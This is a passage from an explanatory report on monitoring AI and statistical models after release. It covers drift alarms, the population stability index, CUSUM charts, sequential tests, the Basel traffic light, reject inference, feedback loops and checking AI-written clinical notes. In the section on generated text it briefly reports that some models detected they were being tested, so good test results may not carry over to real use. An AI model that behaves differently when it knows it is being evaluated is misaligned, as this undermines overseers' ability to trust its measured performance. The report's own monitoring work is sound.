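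The alarms were also more sensitive to some changes than to others. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, a 5% increase in those aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in those over 65. They could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small radiology provider might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

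In Israel, Clalit Health Services uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. Its monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of LDH, an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), researchers then reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. The shift was real but had little effect because the model depended little on LDH. The researchers concluded that the same change in a more influential input could have affected the final score.

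In other cases, performance fell when the inputs changed. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers suddenly switched it to images from another manufacturer's equipment, another age group or another department, its accuracy fell every time, and their drift test detected the change. *The silent trial* reports a sharp fall in performance when a hospital silently ran a model for blocked kidneys on new patients, who were younger on average (35 weeks old instead of 61) and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adapting the model to account for age and side improved it only slightly, so these differences, though the easiest to list, were probably not the main cause. The new images also looked different from the old ones.

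An input alarm is therefore a good reason to measure performance sooner, but it is weak evidence that the system has failed. Outcomes for the sepsis alert arrive quickly, so the hospital should rely mainly on performance and use inputs to find broken data feeds. The lender has little choice but to monitor inputs and outputs for the first year of a loan.

The choice of performance measure matters as much. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study in which models that predict kidney injury kept ranking patients equally well, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this. A lender that tracked only AUROC would likewise miss a doubling of the default rate in every band. Averages can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average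 scores across all 14 conditions changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions changed more. The best measure is usually the one closest to the harm, such as the share of sepsis cases caught or the default rate in each band.

### The population stability index

Lenders have a standard tool for watching a credit score before any defaults are known. The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of applicants in each score band now with the shares when the lender developed the score:

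PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the original share in band *i*, *aᵢ* is the current share, and the sum runs over all the bands. If no share has changed, the index is zero. Each share that has risen or fallen adds to it.

In the worked example, each of the ten bands originally held 10% of applicants. If the riskiest band doubles to 20% and the other nine shrink to 8.9% each, the riskiest band contributes 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, and the other nine together contribute 0.012, so the index is 0.081.

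By custom, lenders take no action when the index is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the score when it is above 0.25. A doubling of the riskiest band therefore needs no action. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis and point out that Lewis did not connect them to any particular size of shift or to the number of applicants.

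The number of applicants matters because two samples from the same population are never identical. With *B* bands and samples of *n* and *m* applicants, the PSI under no real change behaves like (1/*n* + 1/*m*) times a chi-square variable with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a standard statistical distribution whose average is its degrees of freedom, so the expected index is about

(*B* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

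Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, ran 10,000 simulations and found that the index closely followed the shape of the chi-square distribution. For ten bands, the formula gives:

| Applicants in each sample | Average PSI when nothing has changed | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Chance of passing 0.1 when nothing has changed |
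|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | Practically none |

A small lender that reviews 200 applicants at a time would investigate needlessly a third of the time. For a lender that reviews 10,000, the index of 0.081 in the example is 24 times the level that chance would normally reach, yet still below the customary threshold.

Potgieter and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. With 50 borrowers in ten bands and no change, the index crossed the threshold for a rebuild 24% of the time. With 500 borrowers and a moderate shift, it did so only 0.03% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence against the index than it looks, because the true index in that simulation was 0.1, well below the threshold.

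Replacing the fixed threshold with an ordinary significance test creates the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine the share of men among 100,000 customers rising from 50% to 50.5%. Under a standard test, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large is 0.15%, so the lender would declare the population unstable because of a change of half a percentage point.

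It is better to decide in advance how large a shift is tolerable. Potgieter and colleagues' method lets the lender set the largest acceptable change in any band's share, and raises an alarm only if the observed shift is larger than chance would produce in a population at that limit. With 10,000 applicants and a tolerance of two percentage points, the doubled band would trigger an alarm. With a tolerance of five points it would not, because the calculation allows for all ten bands moving by five points at once. A lender should therefore test its chosen tolerance on a few shifts it would want to detect.

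Empty bands are also a problem, because the PSI is infinite if a band held applicants in one period and none in the other. Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample with the average of the two, so it can handle an empty band. At 200 cases per sample, it raised false alarms about 4.3% of the time, below its 5% target, while the PSI's rate went as high as 6.1%. But it detected a real shift only 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the PSI. Neither measure would be much use to a lender at that sample size, since both missed more than two-thirds of real shifts. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample for the chi-square formula.

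### Control charts

The PSI compares two periods. A control chart follows one figure week after week, which suits a problem that builds up slowly. Factories have used them for a century. On the simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, an alarm sounds when a single value is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual form, with one running total for rises and one for falls:

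*S*⁺ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁺ᵢ₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *μ*₀ − *k*)

*S*⁻ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁻ᵢ₋₁ − *xᵢ* + *μ*₀ − *k*)

Here *xᵢ* is the latest value and *μ*₀ is the normal average. The allowance *k* is usually half a standard deviation, and subtracting it each time keeps ordinary variation from building up. Neither total can go below zero. The alarm sounds when either total exceeds a threshold *h*, usually four standard deviations.

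The example hospital admits 350 patients a week, and its sepsis alert normally sounds for about 40 of them, with a standard deviation of about 6. The allowance is then 3 and the threshold 24. Suppose that from week 4 the true average rises to 46 alarms. The upper total adds the number of alarms above 43:

| Week | Alarms | Alarms minus 43 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | +1 | 1 |
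| 3 | 39 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 47 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 45 | +2 | 6 |
| 6 | 49 | +6 | 12 |
| 7 | 43 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 51 | +8 | 20 |
| 9 | 48 | +5 | 25 |

The total passes 24 in week 9, after six weeks of higher counts. No single week comes near 58, the level at which a Shewhart chart would raise an alarm. The hospital still has to find out why the alert sounds more often, since a rise in sepsis would look the same on this chart as a software fault. The lower total is also useful, because a broken laboratory feed would probably make the alert sound less often.

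If the weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve, a CUSUM with these settings detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 8 weeks on average and raises a false alarm about once every 168 weeks. The Shewhart chart raises a false alarm about once every 370 weeks, but takes an average of 44 weeks to detect the same rise.

Real data are less kind. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three CUSUM thresholds on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with 48 runs for each threshold and an artificial shift halfway through every run:

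| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods | 10 periods |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods | 21 periods |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods | 52 periods |

With the threshold at four standard deviations, false alarms came about every 10 periods, compared with the textbook figure of 168. The researchers used a different allowance, which may explain part of the gap, and probably had too few stable periods to estimate the normal spread well. The false alarms were concentrated in 11 of the 48 runs, so a chart that started from a poor baseline kept raising them. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms by four-fifths, with only three fewer detections. A hospital should therefore test a new chart on its own past data before trusting the usual settings.

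### Two-sample tests

Dolin and colleagues divide the comparison of data from before and after release into two stages. The first is a statistical test of whether the data have changed at all. One common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of patients used to be under 70 and now 50% are, the gap at age 70 is 10 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance produces a gap of more than about 6 points only 5% of the time, so this would count as a change. Other tests compare many inputs at once, which catches unusual combinations but requires more data.

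The second stage tests performance, and Dolin and colleagues offer several ways to do it. A hospital can test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin since release, or whether it is now below a fixed minimum. It can also label each prediction right or wrong and test whether the errors now fall on different kinds of patients. This last test can reveal, for example, that an alert has become worse for patients on dialysis and better for everyone else, even if average performance is unchanged.

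In this scheme, a hospital tests performance only after the first stage detects a change in the data. This reduces the work of checking outcomes, but it is safe only if the first stage includes tests that use outcomes. If doctors start treating sepsis differently while the patients stay the same, a test of inputs alone will miss the change. The hospital should also check performance on a fixed schedule.

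### False alarms and detection delay

Suppose the hospital's clinicians review every sepsis case and want to know if the alert's sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 75%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of sepsis cases they need is

*n* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

where *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.85 and 0.75, the answer is 91 cases. At 2% of admissions, that takes 4,550 admissions, or three months. During those months the alert would miss about nine patients whom it would once have caught, and there would still be a one in five chance of failing to detect the fall.

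The delay depends heavily on the size of the fall and on exactly what the hospital tests:

| What the hospital tests | True sensitivity now | Sepsis cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fall from a known 85% | 65% | 25 | Under a month |
| A fall from a known 85% | 75% | 91 | 3 months |
| A fall from a known 85% | 80% | 342 | 11 months |
| A fall from 85%, as measured on 200 cases | 75% | About 150 | 5 months |
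| Whether sensitivity is below a required 80% | 75% | About 420 | 14 months |

The last two rows are closer to what a hospital usually faces. Its 85% baseline is uncertain because it comes from a trial of limited size, and its safety case sets a minimum of 80%. Proving that an alert's sensitivity is below that minimum takes more than a year, even when the true figure is 75%. Waiting for proof would be unwise, and a hospital can reasonably investigate on weaker evidence as long as it accepts more false alarms.

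The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If the hospital runs a separate test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With monthly tests it is 46%. To bring the yearly chance with weekly tests back to 5%, each test would need a false-alarm chance of about 0.1%. But detecting the fall from 85% to 75% at that level takes about 215 sepsis cases, or seven months.

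Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. A hospital that tracks ten measures on each of nine AI systems, and tests each one monthly at the 5% level, should expect between four and five false alarms a month. Staff who get that many will soon stop investigating them, as nurses do with a sepsis alert that is usually wrong. Dolin and colleagues mention methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. If that share is at most 10%, staff know that an alarm is usually worth investigating, however many measures the hospital tracks.

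### Looking after every case

With an ordinary test, it is a mistake for staff to check the results as they come in and stop as soon as something seems wrong, though they naturally want to. If they recalculate the test after every new case and stop at the first result that passes the 5% level, they will eventually raise a false alarm even if the alert is working perfectly.

Sequential tests account for continual checking of the data. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the sepsis alert catches a case, the hospital multiplies the score by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. Each time the alert misses one, it multiplies the score by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. Each factor is how many times more likely that result is if sensitivity has fallen to 75% than if it is still 85%.

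If sensitivity is still 85%, the average factor is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 1.67, which is 1, so the score stays level on average. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at 20 with no more than a 5% risk of a false one. Eleven misses in the first 30 cases would take the score to about 26 and trigger the alarm, while ten would take it to about 14 and the test would continue. If sensitivity has fallen to 75%, the score takes about 95 cases on average to reach 20, close to the 91 of the fixed test.

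This test works best if the fault is present from the start. While the alert is working properly, the score drifts towards zero, and after 200 cases it is typically about 0.003. If sensitivity then fell to 75%, the score would take about 270 more cases, or nine months, to reach 20.

The remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The result is a CUSUM chart of sensitivity, because multiplying the factors is the same as adding their logarithms. It gives up the lifetime guarantee, since a chart that never ends will raise a false alarm sooner or later, but it responds much faster to a fault that begins late. For the sepsis alert, the approximate figures are:

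| Score that triggers the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average cases to detect a fall to 75% | Extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 200 cases (7 months) | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | 700 cases (2 years) | 70 | 7 |
| 55 | 2,200 cases (6 years) | 95 | 10 |
| 150 | 6,000 cases (17 years) | 125 | 13 |

Each step up in the trigger makes false alarms about three times rarer but leads to about three more missed patients. A false alarm here takes some hours of record review, while a delay means missed sepsis, so a trigger of 20 or even 7 seems better than 150. The hospital might choose a higher trigger for a fault if investigating it would mean switching off a useful system.

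*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied a CUSUM chart to the sensitivity of software that reads mammograms. In simulations, the chart raised few false alarms and detected lasting falls quickly. The researchers also charted patient groups separately, but cases can accumulate slowly in small groups. For example, if dialysis patients make up 5% of a hospital's sepsis cases, the hospital would wait almost four years to see 70 cases among them.

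### The Basel traffic light

The Basel test of banks' trading models, introduced in 1996, is a monitoring rule with known error rates. Supervisors count the days in the past 250 on which losses exceeded the model's limit, and classify the result as green (up to four days), yellow (five to nine) or red (ten or more).

The Basel Committee chose the boundaries by calculating how often chance would mislead a supervisor. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities for a sound model, which covers 99% of days, and for models that cover fewer:

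| Share of days the model really covers | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

In a given year, about 11% of sound models fall outside the green zone, and about 44% of models with twice the intended rate of exceedances stay in it. The Committee found no single cut-off that would keep both errors low. If supervisors rejected every model with at least one exceedance, they would reject 92% of sound models. The Committee therefore created a middle zone in which a supervisor asks for more information before deciding.

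The penalties grow with the evidence against the model. Under the Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, a supervisor multiplies the bank's modelled risk by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the yellow zone and by 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is about 13%, which is roughly how much the loss limit would have to rise to move from 98% to 99% coverage if losses followed a bell curve.

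Two details of the rule are worth copying. A day on which the bank cannot calculate the loss or the limit counts as an exceedance, so a bank gains nothing from missing data. The bank also counts exceedances separately for its actual results and for the results it would have had without trading that day, and uses the higher count. Actual results include the effect of traders reacting during the day, which can hide a fault in the model or make a good model look bad.

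The error rates assume that exceedances are independent, but in a crisis they tend to cluster. The rates also apply only to a single check of one year's data. A supervisor who checked the rolling count every day for several years would have a more than 11% chance of seeing a sound model leave the green zone.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) has been superseded. The newer rules keep its zones but call yellow "amber", and they add a test for each trading desk. A desk must stop using its own model to calculate capital requirements if it has more than 12 exceedances in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

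Few large jurisdictions have fully adopted the newer rules. American banks still follow the older rules, according to *Eight US dealers set to dodge FRTB application*. Regulators there issued a new proposal in March 2026, but it had no deadline as of May, according to Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. Britain has delayed the rules on banks' own models until January 2028, and KPMG reports that the PRA consulted in June 2026 on how strict the model tests should be. The European Commission decided the same month to delay full application until the end of 2029, unless EU governments or the Parliament objected, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*.

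The test may also cover fewer banks in future. It affects a bank's capital only if the bank uses its own model rather than a standard formula. Risk managers expect planned reforms to increase banks' use of their own models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

A hospital could still build the same kind of rule for its sepsis alert. The hospital sees about 90 sepsis cases a quarter and, at 85% sensitivity, should expect the alert to miss 13 or 14. It might set green at up to 19 misses, yellow at 20 to 25 and red at 26 or more. An alert with 85% sensitivity would then leave green in about 4% of quarters and almost never reach red, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 75% would stay green in about 24% of quarters. The hospital should count any sepsis patient who received no score as a miss, because otherwise a broken laboratory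 feed could make the alert look better.

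## Monitoring when the right answer is late, hidden or a matter of judgement

Tracking a system's sensitivity over time requires the true outcomes. A lender learns them late for the borrowers it approved and never for the applicants it refused. A successful alert helps prevent some of the cases it predicts, which makes its record look worse. An AI-generated note has no single right answer. Staff must therefore rely on substitute evidence, and each substitute depends on an assumption that can fail.

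### Early signs of default

The lender in the worked example grants 6,000 loans a month. It can count missed first payments after a few weeks, long before defaults. Suppose 2% of borrowers normally miss the first payment, or 120 a month. That count would rarely vary by more than about 22 by chance, so a rise to 150 would stand out in one month's data.

This proxy works only while missed first payments lead to default as often as they used to. If the lender moves the first payment to the day after most customers get paid, fewer people will miss it, but just as many may default later. The lender can also miss the effects of a recession, because borrowers who lose their jobs in month eight will have paid on time in month one.

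Lenders can also compare loans of the same age. Suppose a lender makes 6,000 loans a month, 3% of them (180) normally default, and 30% of those defaults happen within six months. The lender should then see 54 defaults from each month's loans by month six. If it sees 81, it can project 270 in total, or 4.5%. The projection assumes that defaults arrive at the same pace as before. A new offer of payment holidays would make that assumption wrong, because it would delay defaults without necessarily preventing them.

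Other proxies use only applicants' data and scores, so they can miss concept drift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, combined three such indicators and tested them on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial shifts and withholding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every shift that changed the inputs, but never detected concept drift that left the inputs looking the same, which happens when fraudsters copy ordinary customers' spending. Missed payments are more useful for detecting concept drift because they show what borrowers did.

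### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods estimate the accuracy itself, and the simplest uses the model's own probabilities. If an eye-disease model gives its chosen grade an average probability of 88% over 1,000 photographs, about 880 of its answers should be right. Sensitivity can be estimated in a similar way. If a sepsis model's probabilities add up to 200 over all patients and to 170 over those it flags, its estimated sensitivity is 170/200, or 85%.

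These sums are right only if the model is well calibrated. When the link between inputs and outcomes changes, calibration fails, and Solozobov notes that the method then usually overestimates performance. If defaults double in every credit score band, for example, the predicted probabilities will still add up to the old total.

Neural networks also tend to be overconfident even before anything changes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct for this separately for each category, using labelled cases from the model's original setting, and then combine several measures of confidence. They tested the method on three image-sorting tasks, one of them with skin lesions from seven outside collections. Its estimates were off by an average of 3 percentage points for accuracy, 16 for sensitivity and 24 for precision (the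 share of alarms that are correct), compared with 5, 19 and 27 for the best existing methods. An estimate of sensitivity that is typically wrong by 16 points is of little use to a hospital that wants to notice a fall from 85% to 75%. Most of the shifts tested were artificial distortions of everyday photographs, so the errors on hospital data could be larger or smaller.

The reweighting described earlier for conformal guarantees can also estimate accuracy from old cases with known outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this depends on the same assumption of unchanged risks. It would therefore work for an ageing ward but not for a rise in interest rates.

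*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies to AI a method epidemiologists use to judge medical tests when no perfect test exists. Suppose two models test for the same disease in two groups of patients, and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. In each group, staff count how often both models flag the disease, how often neither does, and how often only the first does. This gives six independent figures, three per group, and there are six unknowns: each model's sensitivity and specificity, and the rate of disease in each group. Staff can therefore solve for all six without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

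The calculation assumes that each model is equally accurate in both groups and that the models err independently. If both models miss the same faint signs of disease, the method counts their shared mistake as correct and overestimates their accuracy.

### Stanford's monitor for brain-bleed software

The Ensemble Monitoring Model, built at Stanford, is meant for the many commercial products that show the hospital only a final answer, without probabilities. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tests it on software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The researchers trained five networks of different designs to do the same job, using 18,370 scans from a public collection. For each new scan, the monitor reports how many of the five agree with the product.

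Radiologists helped to set the thresholds. When all five networks agree with the product, the radiologist can be more confident in its answer. When the product reports a bleed and at most two networks agree, or it reports no bleed and none agree, the radiologist should be less confident and read the scan as usual.

The researchers ran the monitor beside an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, 45% of which showed a bleed:

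| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product and all five networks were wrong on 138 scans. These are only about 4% to 5% of the total, but 23% of the product's 592 errors. All six missed a bleed in 117 of them. Most of the 138 scans showed very faint bleeds or something that closely resembled a bleed, and on these scans the monitor would have indicated higher confidence to the radiologist.

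The benefit also depends on how common bleeds are. When the product reported a bleed, rechecking the scans that the monitor doubted improved accuracy by 4.7% if 30% of patients had a bleed and by 38% if 5% did, with false alarms on under 1% of scans. When the product reported no bleed, rechecking improved accuracy by 3.4% at the 30% rate and 0.4% at the 5% rate, with false alarms on 1.1% and 1.4% of scans respectively. These gains assume that radiologists correct every error in the scans they recheck.

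A hospital would need labelled scans to build such a monitor for each new task, and performance kept improving as scans were added, up to about 10,000. Fang and colleagues suggest that a change in agreement over time could reveal drift, but they did not test this. If agreement fell, staff would still have to find out whether the product or the monitor had got worse.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) asks policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring after release. There is a good case for having someone else build the monitor, because a supplier would probably train it on the same data as the product, making it more likely to miss the product's errors.

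### Applicants the lender refused

However long a lender waits, it won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it judges its score only on approved borrowers, it is testing the score on people who were chosen because they scored well. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this can be, using data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

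Lenders have long tried to infer the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues trained a score with each of several methods and tested each one on the random sample. The last column shows the average share of bad loans if the lender approved the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants.

| How the method treats refused applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among approved |
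|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labels each as good or bad with the existing score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Assigns bad loans to each score range at an assumed rate | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Models the approval decision and repayment together | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Labels only the clearest cases, retrains and repeats | 0.817 | 22.1% |

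Most of the methods barely improve on ignoring refused applicants. Even the last one, which the researchers developed themselves, lowers the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points.

They had more success evaluating a score than improving it. Estimating the AUROC from accepted applicants alone gave an error of about 0.12. Their alternative keeps the known outcomes of accepted applicants and draws a random outcome for each refused applicant, using the probability that the existing score gives. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Its error was about 0.01. The method assumes that the existing score is roughly right about refused applicants, but in simulations it was still more accurate than ignoring them when that score was poor.

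Other evidence suggests lenders should not rely on inference alone. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them, and finds that the data cannot determine the quantity an earlier correction was meant to adjust for. The paper's author also co-wrote the earlier analysis. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that 46% of applications in the American lender LendingClub's 2012 records had a credit score below 660, and none of these led to a loan. No weighting method can fill that gap because there are no similar borrowers to weight.

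The small random sample of approvals described earlier gives direct evidence of how refused applicants would have repaid. The lender in the worked example refuses 4,000 people a month. If it approves 2% of them at random, it makes 80 extra loans a month, or 960 a year. Suppose 20% of these default, compared with 3% of ordinary loans. Each random loan stands for 50 refused applicants, so the lender can estimate that about 9,600 of the 48,000 people refused in a year would have defaulted. Another 2,160 defaulters received ordinary loans. The lender can now estimate that, using the score, it refuses about 82% of would-be defaulters and approves about 65% of good payers, neither of which it could have measured without the random loans.

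The lender takes on 192 extra defaults a year, partly offset by interest from the other 768 borrowers. The loss varies with the kind of decision. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the expected score by only about 0.5% to 0.6%. But a debt collector who tries the wrong approach loses much less than a lender who loses the whole loan.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting the cost by controlling how far below the cut-off the lender makes loans and how often, but the lender then learns nothing about applicants below that limit. The experiment can also harm borrowers, since a default may damage their credit record for years. Keeping the random loans small and excluding anyone who plainly cannot afford one would protect them, although the results would not apply to the people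 excluded.

### Alerts that change their own outcomes

The sepsis alert catches 170 of the 200 patients who would develop sepsis in 10,000 admissions. Suppose nurses respond to its alarms and early treatment prevents half of those 170 cases. The hospital's records will show 85 flagged cases and the 30 that the alert missed. Recorded sensitivity falls from 85% to 74%, and only 7% of the 1,150 alarms look right. The more the treatment helps, the worse the record looks:

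| Flagged cases that treatment prevents | Recorded sepsis cases | Recorded sensitivity | Alarms that look right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85% | 15% |
| A quarter | About 158 | 81% | 11% |
| Half | 115 | 74% | 7% |
| Three-quarters | About 73 | 59% | 4% |

A control chart would flag this success as a fault. If nurses then began to ignore the alarms, recorded sensitivity would climb back to 85%. The bias can also make recorded sensitivity too high, for example when an alarm prompts the antibiotic orders that count towards the definition of sepsis. In lending, a higher interest rate for applicants with poor scores makes their repayments harder to meet, so the score may help to cause the defaults it predicts.

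*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to correct for the effect of clinicians' actions on a model's measured accuracy. Its example is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Clinicians can book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. If they mostly do so for patients the model flags, its high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are, and its low-risk predictions look more accurate.

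One remedy is to decide treatment partly at random, with known probabilities. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could withhold one alarm in ten. Of the 170 flagged patients who would develop sepsis without an alarm, about 17 would get none, and each would count as ten in the calculation. The estimated sensitivity would on average equal the true value of 85%, but with so few patients it could easily be anywhere from 75% to 89%. If alarms prevent half of the cases they flag, withholding them would also cause eight or nine more people to develop sepsis.

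Withholding alarms is hard to justify when there is reason to think the alert helps. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of an alert called TREWS at five hospitals, where death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomize response times, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. But a hospital that finds the result convincing should not withhold alarms for its sickest patients. Withholding is easier to defend before the hospital has adopted the alert, or for patients whose scores are just above the threshold, where doctors do not know whether an alarm helps. The hospital would still need ethical approval, and a result for borderline patients would not show how the alert performs for the rest.

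The hospital can instead leave care unchanged and adjust the figures. It estimates how likely each patient was to receive early treatment, then gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. A flagged patient who had only a 20% chance of going untreated, and did go untreated, counts as five patients. This assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the staff, but a nurse may have acted on something unrecorded, such as a patient looking grey. It also assumes that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated. Feng and colleagues point out that this assumption is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because staff who trust a model will treat nearly everyone it flags.

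They also tried checking whether the model's predicted risks were too extreme among patients who received the same treatment. This does not need an estimate of each patient's chance of treatment, but it still assumes that the records contain the reasons for the staff's treatment choices. Across 12 simulated situations, it was consistently the best of the adjusted methods at detecting a fault. The unadjusted chart was sometimes the fastest and sometimes one of the slowest. Randomised data sped up detection only in some situations. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), an earlier paper on the problem, also recommends checking predictions within groups in this way. A hospital using the Epic model would have to convert the model's scores into probabilities before using this method.

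A simpler check is for clinicians to review a sample of alarms and judge whether each patient needed treatment when the alarm sounded. An alarm can then count as correct even if treatment prevented the outcome it predicted. The reviewers should not know which patients had alarms, so the sample must include some patients without one.

### Checking generated text

A hospital can test a note-writing tool repeatedly on a fixed set of recorded consultations, each with a list of facts that the note must contain. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which the language model GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. A changed answer is not always worse, and the answers can vary even from one minute to the next, so the hospital should run each case several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

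A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because it lacks new drugs and new kinds of patient, and the supplier may tune the product to it. Some models have detected that they were being tested, according to Rao and colleagues, so good results may not carry over to the ward. The hospital can reduce these problems by keeping the set private, replacing part of it every year and making the cases look like ordinary work.

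Expert review of real notes avoids these problems but costs more. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something the consultation did not support, and the notes left out about 3.5% of what was said. A note has about 29 sentences, and the clinicians rated 84 of the unsupported sentences as major errors, or nearly one for every five notes. The researchers were testing different set-ups, some of them poor, so a finished product may do better.

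AI medical advice has produced errors at a similar scale. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, or 7.8%. In 118 visits, the AI's advice fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, so an error rate alone does not show whether patients are worse off.

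Banks publish few comparable figures for their customer assistants, so a bank usually has to measure its own assistant. Replies that quote a fee or an interest rate are easy to check because the figure is either right or wrong. The bank needs reviewers to identify replies that are accurate but unsuitable, such as a description of a loan to a customer who has just mentioned losing a job.

A second AI model can review every note or reply, but its judgements need checking too. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that an independent model agreed with the answer key on 91% of general tasks. When a model instead checked its answers against its own most common answer, it counted its confident mistakes as successes. Medical notes are harder to mark than tasks with an answer key. The two clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues differed widely over omissions, so a model could not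 have agreed closely with both.

Clinicians can correct the model reviewer's figures by checking samples of both the notes it flags and the notes it passes. Suppose it reads 10,000 notes and flags 6% of them. Clinicians check 200 flagged notes and find that half contain a serious error, then check 400 unflagged notes and find serious errors in 1%. The true error rate is about 3.9% (half of the 6%, plus 1% of the other 94%), and the model reviewer missed roughly a quarter of the notes with errors. The estimate of missed errors rests on only four notes, so the hospital should keep adding to the unflagged sample.

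### Testing the human reviewer

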